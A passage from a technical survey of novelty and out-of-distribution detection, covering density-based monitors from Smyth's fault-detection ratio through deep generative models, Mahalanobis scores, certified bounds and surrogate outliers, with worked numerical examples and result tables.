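Christopher Bishop used input density for a related purpose at about the same time. He presented a first version of *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* at a conference in Amsterdam in September 1993. Industrial companies were reluctant to rely on neural networks because it was hard to show that the outputs would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified inputs unlike the training data as an important source of errors and proposed a way to measure how novel each input was.

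Bishop studied how the novelty of an input related to the reliability of a neural network's output. The network monitored oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry a mixture such as oil, water and gas. Where the density of the training data is low, the network has probably seen too few examples to predict well, so an operator should distrust its output.

This use of density needs no "unknown" class. Low density is a sign that the network's answer may be unreliable, whatever the cause. A known condition can also produce low density if it occurs under circumstances missing from the training data, and a fault classifier may well be wrong then too. Under Smyth's formula, such a window would count as evidence for an unseen fault.

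### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

Deep networks seemed to offer a way around the limit on features, since they can fit densities to whole images with thousands of pixel values. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether such densities detect novelty. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z$ of the same size, and training makes $z$ follow a simple density $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

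$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left\lvert \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right\rvert$$

The second term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. A flow therefore gives an exact density, unlike many deep models.

The table shows the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher density.

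| Known images | Novel images | Known test images (bits) | Novel images (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | SVHN (house numbers) | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.96 | 1.83 |

In both cases the novel images had the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.08 bits per value adds up to 3,300 bits, which makes the density of a typical house number about $10^{994}$ times higher. A monitor that flagged low densities would be less likely to flag the house numbers than the photographs in its training set.

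The whole distribution of scores for house numbers was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the reversal. It also appeared in two other kinds of deep model. Averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it, and stopping the training early would not have removed it either. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

### Testing the explanations

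Nalisnick and colleagues first traced the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average image, but SVHN's pixel variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. If a density peaks near the average image, data closer to that image receive higher densities. Consistent with this, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the densities of both datasets. However, the mathematical argument is a rough approximation, and its strongest version covers only flows that stretch space equally for every image.

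A broader explanation is that deep models give simple images high densities. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) tested this with images of random noise, made increasingly simple by merging neighbouring pixels into larger blocks. The densities rose as the images became simpler. Across data sets, plain single-colour images had the highest densities and pure noise had the lowest. A measure of complexity that ignored the training data would have detected novel images with about the same accuracy as the models.

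*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found the same pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) found it within a single dataset, the CIFAR-10 test set, where many independently trained models gave the highest densities to images with smooth backgrounds and little detail.

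Even a good model might behave this way because there are far more possible photographs than single-colour images. If each of three colour channels has 256 levels, there are $2^{24}$ single-colour images. Suppose a model gives all of them together a probability of about one in a billion, or $2^{-30}$. Each then gets $2^{-54}$ on average, which is 0.02 bits per dimension, compared with 3.46 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. Under this model, a single-colour image of any kind is very unlikely to occur, yet each one is far more probable than any particular photograph. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) also connects complexity, volume and density in this way.

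Other researchers blamed the models' inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that determine how a model treats inputs unlike its training data. Flows trained on pixels tend to learn how neighbouring pixels relate instead of what the picture shows, a bias that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) also cites. This bias may well contribute, but the design of flows cannot be the whole cause, because models with very different designs also rank simple images highest.

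*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) proposed a more specific cause, the choice of $p_z$. A standard Gaussian has one peak, whereas images from several classes form several clusters, so the paper suggested using a mixture for $p_z$. The choice of $p_z$ can't explain every case either, because PixelCNN, one of the models that Nalisnick and colleagues tested, also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers. It predicts each pixel from earlier ones and has no $p_z$.

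The explanation based on typical sets puts the fault in the detection rule. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away from it, give or take a unit or two. This shell is the typical set. A point at the centre has a far higher density than any real sample and is still a clear anomaly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. For a batch of $m$ inputs, the test is

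$$\left\lvert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(x_j) - \text{average } \log p \text{ on known data}\right\rvert > \varepsilon$$

It detected the novel images in several cases where a simple threshold had failed. But it cannot detect novel inputs whose densities fall in the usual range, and such inputs are a real risk when the unseen class is about as complex as the known ones. For example, a flow trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gave CIFAR images only modestly higher densities than ImageNet test images. Novelty is harder to detect in single inputs than in batches, because known images also vary widely in complexity and therefore in density.

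Typicality and complexity are compatible explanations. Typicality explains why a high density does not prove that an input is familiar, and complexity predicts which inputs will have a high density. Both are reasons to divide the known-class density by a second density that captures how simple an image is, such as one from a general image model or a compression program. This is Smyth's ratio with a better unseen-class density than the uniform one. Alternatively, a designer can keep the ratio simple and change the features.

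### Gaussians on a classifier's features

The layers inside an image classifier turn pixels into features that help to separate the classes, and these depend less on details such as background texture. In 2018 Lee and colleagues fitted Gaussians to such features, one for each known class, with a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. If $z$ is the feature vector and $\mu_k$ the mean of class $k$, the squared Mahalanobis distance to that class is

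$$D_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)$$

The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. Since $\log p(z \mid k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D_k(z)$ plus a constant, this amounts to using a Gaussian mixture with one component per class and scoring each input by its nearest component alone.

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose two sensors on the same shaft have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by one standard deviation, the squared distance is 1.05. If one rises and the other falls by the same amount, the squared distance is 20, so the score detects the mismatch that naive Bayes would miss.

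Sharing one covariance matrix across classes reduces the data needed, because a matrix for 512 features has 131,328 separate entries. It also suits softmax networks, whose last layer computes class scores that are linear in the features, as Gaussians with equal covariances do. However, linear scores do not imply Gaussian features, so a network can classify well with features that are far from Gaussian. Outliers among the training features can also distort $\Sigma$ and bring novel inputs closer to the known classes, a weakness that *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) tries to correct.

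### OpenHybrid

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, replaced the Gaussians with a flow and trained it together with the classifier. In their system, OpenHybrid, an encoder network turns each image into 512 features. A classifier and a flow both receive these features, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{density}}$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the negative log density of the features in bits per dimension, and $\lambda$ was 1. The system labels an image "unknown" if its log density is below a threshold, which Zhang and colleagues set at the lowest log density in the training set plus a fixed margin. Otherwise the classifier chooses the label. The system uses no prior probability and no density for unseen classes.

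Zhang and colleagues trained their model on some classes of a dataset and treated the rest as unseen. The table shows the AUROC for four datasets, averaged over five random choices of the known classes. DIGLM is an earlier hybrid model that applies a flow directly to the pixels and classifies from the flow's output.

| Collection | Softmax confidence | DIGLM | Best earlier non-flow method | OpenHybrid |
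| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.643 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.922 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.583 | 0.895 | 0.950 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.520 | 0.748 | 0.793 |

With all of CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel images, OpenHybrid reached an AUROC of 0.998, so the reversal disappeared. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the encoder produces features that suit a flow with a single peak, but they could not prove it. Telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was harder, with an AUROC of 0.951 when CIFAR-10 was the known data and 0.856 when CIFAR-100 was.

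To check whether joint training mattered, they also trained the encoder and classifier first, froze them, and then fitted the flow. The F-score, which combines missed and false assignments, fell from 0.942 to 0.847 on MNIST and from 0.865 to 0.791 on CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues later also found that a detector benefits from learning the classes. However, the F-score depends on the threshold, and both versions used the same margin of 80, so some of the gap may come from that margin suiting the jointly trained version better.

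Under joint training, the encoder can raise the density of every training example by moving all the features closer together, while larger classifier weights compensate. The experiments evidently avoided a harmful collapse, but the loss formula does not rule one out. Because the features can shrink in this way, the density also has no fixed scale. To use it in Bayes' rule, a designer would have to define the unseen-class density on the same features after training.

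### Features from large pretrained models

Current methods usually take features from a large image model that someone has already trained, and fit a simple density afterwards. One popular choice needs no assumed shape. It measures the distance $r$ from a new feature vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among $n$ training examples, which implies a density of

$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r^d}$$

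where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, regard this as more flexible than Gaussians or flows.

*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports such a score for DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. The known classes were the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the score missed 5.7% of the photographs in iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but 43% of those in SUN, a collection of scenes. The average miss rate over four collections was 28%.

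*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compared densities across many pretrained models, using ImageNet-1K as the known data and five collections of novel images. Averaged over twelve models, softmax confidence missed 52.7% of the novel images at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the nearest-neighbour score missed 40.1%. The table gives results for four of the models and includes the Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features.

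| Image model | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbour | Rescaled Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet-1K only | 56.5% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| BEiTv2 | 52.2% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| DeiT3-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 58.1% | 35.9% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 44.8% | 34.3% | 25.3% |

Densities on good features outperformed softmax confidence in all four cases, but even the best combination missed a quarter of the novel images. The larger ImageNet has many more classes, so the last two models had probably seen some of the "novel" objects during pretraining. A fault monitor could benefit similarly only if its features came from recordings of many machines and faults.

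To stop differences in length from dominating the covariance matrix, the rescaling divides each feature vector $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, where $\lVert z\rVert$ is its length. Setting $\beta = 0$ changes nothing, and $\beta = 1$ gives every vector length one. The best $\beta$ varied between models, and Janiak and colleagues found a way to choose it using only data from known classes. They estimate how many directions the data vary in locally and how quickly the variation within classes falls off from the widest direction to the narrowest. The product of these two estimates predicted how well the detectors worked. Classification accuracy predicted this poorly, even when models differed in accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

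They also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, $D_k(z) - D_0(z)$, where $D_0$ is the distance under one broad Gaussian fitted to all the known data. This improved on the ordinary distance in most settings, especially for models that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Up to a constant, the difference is minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the class Gaussian's density to the broad Gaussian's. The method therefore matches Smyth's ratio if the broad Gaussian serves as the unseen-class density. It assumes that data from an unseen class vary like the known data as a whole but belong to none of the clusters.

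Janiak and colleagues then repeated the detection using only some directions in feature space. For one ViT model, the best results came mainly from the directions in which the known data varied least. Keeping only the directions with the most variation would therefore have discarded much of that model's evidence of novelty.

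## Choosing a density for data from unseen classes

There are no data to fit or check the unseen-class density, $p(x \mid U)$, so Smyth called the choice "basically ill-posed" and considered the need for such a density the method's main weakness. For the antennas, Smyth and Mellstrom worked out which feature values were physically possible and spread the density evenly over them.

### A uniform density within physical limits

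The three features were the motor current's autoregressive weights, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$. Smyth and Mellstrom limited the weights by assuming that the current is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. With $\phi_1 = 1.1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$, for example, each reading would be about 10% larger than the last, and the current would grow without limit. The weights describe a stationary process only if

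$$\phi_1 + \phi_2 < 1, \qquad \phi_2 - \phi_1 < 1, \qquad -1 < \phi_2 < 1$$

These conditions define a triangle with corners at (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (0, 1). Its area is 4, so the uniform density over it is 1/4.

Smyth and Mellstrom's 1993 report prints the third condition as $-1 < \phi_1 < 1$. This must be a slip, because it would leave $\phi_2$ without a lower limit, and a uniform density can't cover an infinite region. The report's diagram of the allowed region also has an axis running from −2 to 2, which matches the range of $\phi_1$ in the standard triangle.

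A sensor converts the motor current to a voltage, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 20 millivolts (mV) in normal operation. After watching the signal under many conditions, Smyth and Mellstrom judged that no fault would push $\sigma$ above 1 volt. They therefore gave $\sigma$ a uniform density of 1 per volt between 0 and 1 volt, and treated it as independent of the weights. The unseen-class density is then 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 everywhere in the allowed region.

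Smyth's patent generalizes this method. The designer finds a lower and an upper limit for each feature. For instance, the energy available to the machine can limit a signal's variance. The density is then the product of the reciprocals of the ranges. This assumes a rectangular region. For the two weights, the rectangle has an area of 8, twice that of the triangle, so the density is half as high. Smyth recommends the uniform density only when the designer knows nothing beyond the ranges.

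Values outside the limits need a separate rule. A fault can make the current non-stationary, and the estimated weights may then fall outside the triangle. The unseen-class density is zero there, so Bayes' rule would give the unknown state a probability of zero when the readings are most unusual. Smyth and Mellstrom therefore set the probability of the normal state to zero whenever the weights leave the triangle. A standard deviation above 1 volt would need the same treatment.

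### How the limits set the threshold

The limits determine the height of the uniform density and therefore the monitor's threshold on the known-class density. An invented example shows how much they matter. Suppose that normal is the only known class, and that its three features are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 0.1 for each weight and 0.005 volts for $\sigma$. Let $r$ be a window's distance from the normal average, with each feature measured in its own standard deviations. The normal density is then $1270\,e^{-r^2/2}$. If the normal and unknown states have equal prior probabilities, the monitor flags a window when this density is below 0.25, which means

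$$r > \sqrt{2 \ln\frac{1270}{0.25}} \approx 4.1$$

The table repeats the calculation for other upper limits on $\sigma$, assuming that the normal average is well inside the triangle.

| Upper limit on $\sigma$ | Unseen-class density | Flag beyond | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 V | 2.5 | 3.5 standard deviations | 1 in 170 windows |
| 1 V | 0.25 | 4.1 standard deviations | 1 in 1,500 windows |
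| 10 V | 0.025 | 4.7 standard deviations | 1 in 13,000 windows |

The distance changes slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the density, but each tenfold widening cuts false alarms about ninefold and makes the monitor miss more. For example, a window with $\sigma$ = 42 mV and normal weights lies 4.4 standard deviations from the average. The monitor flags it if the upper limit is 1 volt but accepts it if the limit is 10 volts, even though whether a fault could produce 10 volts has little bearing on whether 42 mV is normal.

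Errors in the limits multiply with each added feature. If a designer makes every range twice as wide as it needs to be, the density is 8 times too low with three features and 4,096 times too low with twelve. This is another reason to keep the density model small.

Smyth and Mellstrom claimed that a method using physical limits should in principle beat any outlier detector. Inside those limits, however, a uniform density for unseen classes ranks windows in the same order as the normal density, so it cannot outperform a threshold on the normal density there.

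Moving the limits trades missed faults against false alarms, so they suggested choosing the density to minimise the expected cost of both. This is sensible, but the density then no longer describes possible faults. In the example, an engineer who wants one false alarm a day with equal priors has to set the upper limit at about 17 volts, although no fault is supposed to exceed 1 volt. Lowering the prior for the unknown state has the same effect as widening the limits. With the limit at 1 volt, a prior of 2% already moves the threshold to 5.0 standard deviations.

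### Uniform in volts or in log volts

Even a designer who is certain of the limits has to decide what the density is uniform in. Spreading it evenly over $\sigma$ from 0 to 1 volt implies that 96% of unseen faults have a standard deviation above 40 mV, twice the normal value. An engineer who thinks of faults as multiplying the fluctuations might instead spread the density evenly over the logarithm of $\sigma$, from 1 mV to 1 volt. Half of the unseen faults would then fall below 32 mV. In terms of $\sigma$, this second density is

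$$p(\sigma \mid U) = \frac{1}{\sigma \ln 1000}$$

At 20 mV it equals 7.2 per volt, about seven times the density that is uniform in volts.

In the example, the choice hardly affects the alarm for large fluctuations when the weights are normal. The monitor flags windows above 41 mV with the density uniform in volts and above 39 mV with the logarithmic one. The choice matters much more for small fluctuations. A current with no fluctuation is only four standard deviations below the average, so with the density uniform in volts the unknown state gets a probability of 37%, and the monitor accepts the window. With the logarithmic density, the monitor flags everything below about 4 mV, including the quiet signal that a failing sensor could produce.

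Smyth and Mellstrom gave no reason for preferring volts. Physical knowledge about how faults act could settle the matter, but a range alone can't.

### Why a perfect density model does not help

Le Lan and Dinh's percentile example already showed that flagging low-density inputs without choosing a density for unseen classes can fail, even when the model fits the known data very well. They argue more generally that an invertible change of features loses no information, so it should not change which inputs count as anomalies, but it can change which inputs have a low density.

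Their first proof shows that a suitable change of features can produce almost any densities. With one feature $x$ of density $p(x)$, choose any continuous positive score $s(x)$ that stays above some minimum, and define a new feature

$$z(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

The new feature stretches the axis by a factor of $p/s$ at each point. This divides the density by the same factor, so the density of $z$ is $p \div (p/s) = s$. The score could be low for every typical reading and high for every fault. With several features, transforming one of them this way is enough.

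Requiring features with a known distribution, such as the standard Gaussian that a flow is trained to match, does not solve the problem when there are at least two features. Le Lan and Dinh's second proof shows that, for any two points, some change of features swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was. The construction first makes the data locally uniform, then rotates a small neighbourhood by half a turn so that the two points change places. The rotation fades out with distance, so points further away do not move. Testing for unusually high densities as well as low ones does not help either, because the same swap can make that test fail too.

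These transformations are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design features to defeat a detector. But they note that features often come from processing, such as the tuning of a camera, that nobody chose with novelty in mind. The choice between volts and log volts is a mild example. The proofs show that a density threshold is not guaranteed to work, but it may still work well on features that suit the problem.

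One of their examples needs no transformation. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all in a range of near-black shades. About one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey just outside the near-black range. A person looking at the picture would see the white pixels as the anomalies. But the white pixels are all almost the same shade, so their small share of the probability is concentrated in a tiny region, and their density matches that of the near-black pixels. A density threshold therefore flags only the dark grey pixels. In the same way, a rare condition with very consistent readings can have a high density.

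Le Lan and Dinh therefore favour scoring by the ratio of two densities, as Smyth's formula does, but accept that this requires "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". The guess could be, for example, the known data with noise added, or a broader collection that contains the known data. They also cite a result by others that no test can beat chance if nothing is assumed about how the anomalies are distributed.

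### A broad Gaussian mixture for everything else

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, modeled the known data with one Gaussian mixture and outside data with another, using 100 Gaussians in each. They fitted the outside mixture to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs meant to approximate all possible images. They also considered a uniform density for images, as the least informative choice, but preferred real examples.

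Their formula is nearly the same as Smyth's. With $m$ known classes and $\lambda = \pi/(1-\pi)$ as before,

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(i \mid x, K)\, p(x \mid K) + \frac{\lambda}{m}\, p(x \mid U)}{p(x \mid K) + \lambda\, p(x \mid U)}$$

The formula splits the probability of the unknown state evenly between the $m$ known classes instead of adding an extra class, so an input far from the training data gets a probability of about $1/m$ for each of them. Meinke and Hein set $\lambda$ to 1 and trained the class model and both mixtures together.

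The outside Gaussians have to be wider than the known-class ones. Suppose there is one feature and one Gaussian of each kind, with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 for the known data and 2 for the outside data. At a distance $d$ from the centre,

$$\frac{p(x \mid K)}{p(x \mid U)} = 2\,e^{-3d^2/8}$$

The ratio of the known-class density to the outside density is 2 at the centre, 0.07 at a distance of 3 and 0.00017 at a distance of 5. If the widths were swapped, the known-class density would be about 5,900 times the outside density at a distance of 5, and the model would treat all distant readings as familiar. To prevent this, Meinke and Hein keep every outside Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest known-class Gaussian during training. Unlike the uniform density, a Gaussian is above zero everywhere, so the formula needs no special rule for readings beyond the limits.

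Their theorem follows from the bound

$$p(i \mid x) \le \frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{p(x \mid K)}{p(x \mid U)}\right)$$

The ratio tends to zero far from the training data. For any small $\varepsilon$, the theorem gives a distance from the nearest training example beyond which no class can have a probability above $(1+\varepsilon)/m$. This holds for any class model, even a ReLU network that grows more confident with distance from the data, because the densities give its output almost no weight that far out.

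A second result bounds the confidence for all inputs within a distance $R$ of a point. The bound uses the value of each known-class Gaussian at the closest that any of these inputs could be to its center, and the value of each outside Gaussian at the farthest. In the one-feature example with ten classes, for readings between 5 and 7, the known-class density is at most its value at 5, and the outside density is at least its value at 7. The ratio of the known-class density to the outside density is therefore at most 0.0034, and the confidence in any class is at most 10.3% throughout the interval.

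Meinke and Hein tested this on images of random noise. They computed the largest ball around each of 200 noise images in which their model could give no class a probability above 1.1 times an equal share, or 11% with ten classes. They then searched each ball for the image that gave each method its highest confidence, and counted the search as successful if the method scored that image as more familiar than the median real image. The table gives the results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, along with the ordinary AUROC for house numbers and for CIFAR-100 photographs.

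| Method | Successful attacks | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Classification error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 100% | 0.958 | 0.873 | 5.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 0.915 | 0.828 | 5.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 0.988 | 0.953 | 4.7% |
| Training against such attacks | 0% | 0.937 | 0.869 | 6.1% |
| Two Gaussian mixtures | 0% | 0.982 | 0.942 | 5.8% |

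The last method's score on attacks was certain in advance because Meinke and Hein chose the balls using that method's own guarantee. The other methods' failures are more informative. Outlier exposure detected ordinary noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.988, but the search always found a nearby image that fooled it.

### Inputs close to the known data

The guarantee covers inputs far from the known data, but a developing fault may change the readings only slightly. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) state in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the two mixtures give no meaningful guarantee for inputs similar to the known data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, attribute this to Gaussian mixtures being too crude for complex images. The good result on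 CIFAR-100 photographs therefore probably came from training the class model to give low-confidence predictions on outside images, with little contribution from the densities.

The theorem's guarantee may also fail to apply to bounded features. If the theorem requires a distance larger than a sensor's range, no possible reading is far enough away.

The 2020 paper bounds the network directly, without mixtures. Given a small range for every pixel, the method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take, which gives an upper limit on the confidence. Training lowers this limit around outside images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the method guaranteed that changing each pixel by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not raise a CIFAR-10 network's confidence in any class above 22.7%. The bounds become loose in deep networks, so the networks had to be shallow, and their accuracy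 on CIFAR-10 was only about 91%.

The 2021 method returns to two models. A small network with guaranteed bounds estimates $p(K \mid x)$ directly by telling known images from outside ones, and an ordinary deep network classifies. The same formula joins them, which gives

$$p(i \mid x) \le \frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\; p(K \mid x)$$

An upper limit on $p(K \mid x)$ over a neighbourhood is thus enough to limit the confidence there, whatever the classifier outputs. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy. Their method divides the task much as Smyth's does, except that a network trained on outside examples replaces both densities. It guarantees that small changes to a rejected image will not make the network accept it, but not that the network will reject an image from an unseen class in the first place.

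### Real examples as stand-ins

All these methods depend on the choice of stand-ins, also called surrogate outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) advise choosing stand-ins that cover every possible input, because the best score $p(K \mid x)$ is undefined where neither the known data nor the stand-ins occur.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested the approach on a practical problem, diagnosing disease in apple leaves. The known classes were healthy leaves and four diseases, with 8,527 training photographs. The stand-ins were 1,600 general photographs of other things. The novel images showed cars, textures and flowers, and none were used to train any method.

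| Method | Uses stand-ins | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | No | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Separate yes/no output per class | No | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra "unknown" class | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Softmax confidence was worse than chance on flowers, so the network typically gave higher confidence to a disease label for a flower than to one for a leaf. Separate outputs help because they need not sum to one, so the network can reject every class. Energy is a score computed from the sizes of the class scores, which softmax discards. Fine-tuning lowers the energy of known images and raises that of the stand-ins. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this kind of training, if perfect, ranks inputs by $p(K \mid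 x)$, as an extra class does.

Shah excludes the extra class from the comparison and calls it an upper bound because it uses labelled outliers in training. However, outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The near-perfect scores count in favour of an explicit unknown class, though some of the gap may come from training, since that network started from general image features while the other two continued from the leaf classifier. A bigger limitation is that telling leaves from cars is easy. Shah removed the rarer classes from the data, so the test includes no unseen leaf disease, which is what a grower would most need to detect.

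Stand-ins are least reliable for such close cases. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that when the stand-ins come from a different dataset, a detector tends to learn differences between the datasets instead of between classes. On machine data, for example, a network could learn to recognise another sensor's noise or sampling. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that even carefully chosen stand-ins may not match the fine distinctions of the task, and that accommodating many kinds of outlier can reduce accuracy on the known classes.

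Drawing the stand-ins from the same source doesn't guarantee good detection either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as stand-ins. Outlier exposure averaged an AUROC of only 0.86 on novel images from other collections. The paper's own method raised classification accuracy from 77.3% to 78.9% but lowered the average AUROC to 0.81.

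A large collection can also contain the known classes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein removed the CIFAR images from 80 Million Tiny Images and still found pictures of CIFAR-10 classes in what remained. Training on these as outliers makes the network less confident on ordinary inputs. An engineer who uses unlabelled recordings from a fleet of machines faces the same risk, since most of the recordings will show normal operation.

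Some methods generate stand-ins from the known data, by mixing or rotating examples or by sampling from the low-density edges of each class. A monitoring team without outside recordings could use these methods. But from stand-ins sampled where the known density is low, the network mostly learns where that density is low, so they add little information about real faults. Recordings of a known fault would be more realistic stand-ins, but they would have to be withheld from the class model, which then couldn't identify that fault.

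### When a plain threshold is enough

For a single window, a team can skip the unseen-class density and use held-out normal data to set a threshold on the known-class density. Smyth objected to this approach because the threshold is hard to choose. That is true if the threshold has to reflect the probability of unseen faults, but choosing it is easy if the aim is a fixed false alarm rate.

Recent results on sensor-like data support this option. In *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) trained networks on a large public archive of time series and used other datasets as the novel data. The table shows the AUROC in the harder tests, where the novel series resembled the known ones.

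| Method | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.545 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.919 |
| Their network, distance-based score | 0.939 |
| The same network with outlier data | 0.941 |

Switching from confidence to distance made a large difference. Adding outlier data had almost no effect, though Lunardi and colleagues find that it helps more when the training data cover few conditions. Their novel series came from other datasets, often with different sensors, so the figures may be too optimistic for a new fault recorded by the same sensors on the same machine.

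A threshold gives only a yes or no. Weighing an unseen fault against the known ones, or combining weak evidence from many windows, requires a probability, and calculating that probability requires a density for the unseen classes. A practical compromise is to keep the uniform density but choose its height so that normal data produce a tolerable number of false alarms. The height then depends on the assumed prior.

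## Setting or estimating the probability of an unseen class

Bayes' rule also needs $\pi$, the prior probability of an unseen class. A designer has to choose it by judgement or estimate it from records other than the training data.

### The designer's judgement

Smyth bases $\pi$ on the designer's belief about how often the system will be in an unknown state. As a practical choice, he suggests making the unknown state at least as likely as any single known fault. This is plausible because the unknown state covers thousands of rare faults. If the most common known fault occupies 1% of the windows in service, $\pi$ should then be at least 1%.

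However, the prior for a window depends on how long faults last as well as how often they start. If unseen faults start ten times as often as the most common known fault but last a hundredth as long, they occupy a tenth as many windows, and Smyth's rule sets $\pi$ too high. This could easily happen on the antennas, where Smyth believed many of the unknown states lasted only a few seconds.

The choice of prior matters most for borderline windows. In the earlier worked example, one window had an unseen-class density 25 times its known-class density, and the class model gave fault A a probability of 90%. The table shows how this window's result changes with the prior.

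| Prior probability of an unseen class | Unknown | Fault A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.4% | 88% |
| 1% | 20% | 72% |
| 2% | 34% | 60% |
| 5% | 57% | 39% |
| 10% | 74% | 24% |

The probability of the unknown state passes 50% when the prior reaches about 3.8%. Two competent engineers could easily choose priors on either side of that figure and so disagree about the window. They would agree about a window with a density ratio of 5,000, because its probability of being unknown is 83% even with a prior of 0.1%.

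### Recovering the scores of unseen classes from a mixture

Machines in service produce plenty of unlabelled data, some of which may come from unseen classes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* how to use such data to set a detector's threshold. One example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples. Biologists may know roughly what share of the insects will belong to species missing from the training set, and they want to flag, say, 95% of the insects from those species.

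The method needs a clean set, which contains only known classes, and an unlabelled set, in which a share $\pi$ comes from unseen classes. The team trains a novelty detector on clean data. Let $F_K(s)$ be the share of known-class inputs with a novelty score of $s$ or less, and let $F_U(s)$ and $F_m(s)$ be the same for unseen classes and for the unlabelled mixture. Then

$$F_m(s) = (1-\pi)\,F_K(s) + \pi\,F_U(s)$$

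and therefore

$$F_U(s) = \frac{F_m(s) - (1-\pi)\,F_K(s)}{\pi}$$

The team can measure both curves on the right-hand side. If it also knows $\pi$, it can work out how inputs from unseen classes score without identifying any of them. To detect a share $1-q$ of these inputs, it picks the highest threshold at which $F_U$ is no more than $q$, which minimizes false alarms.

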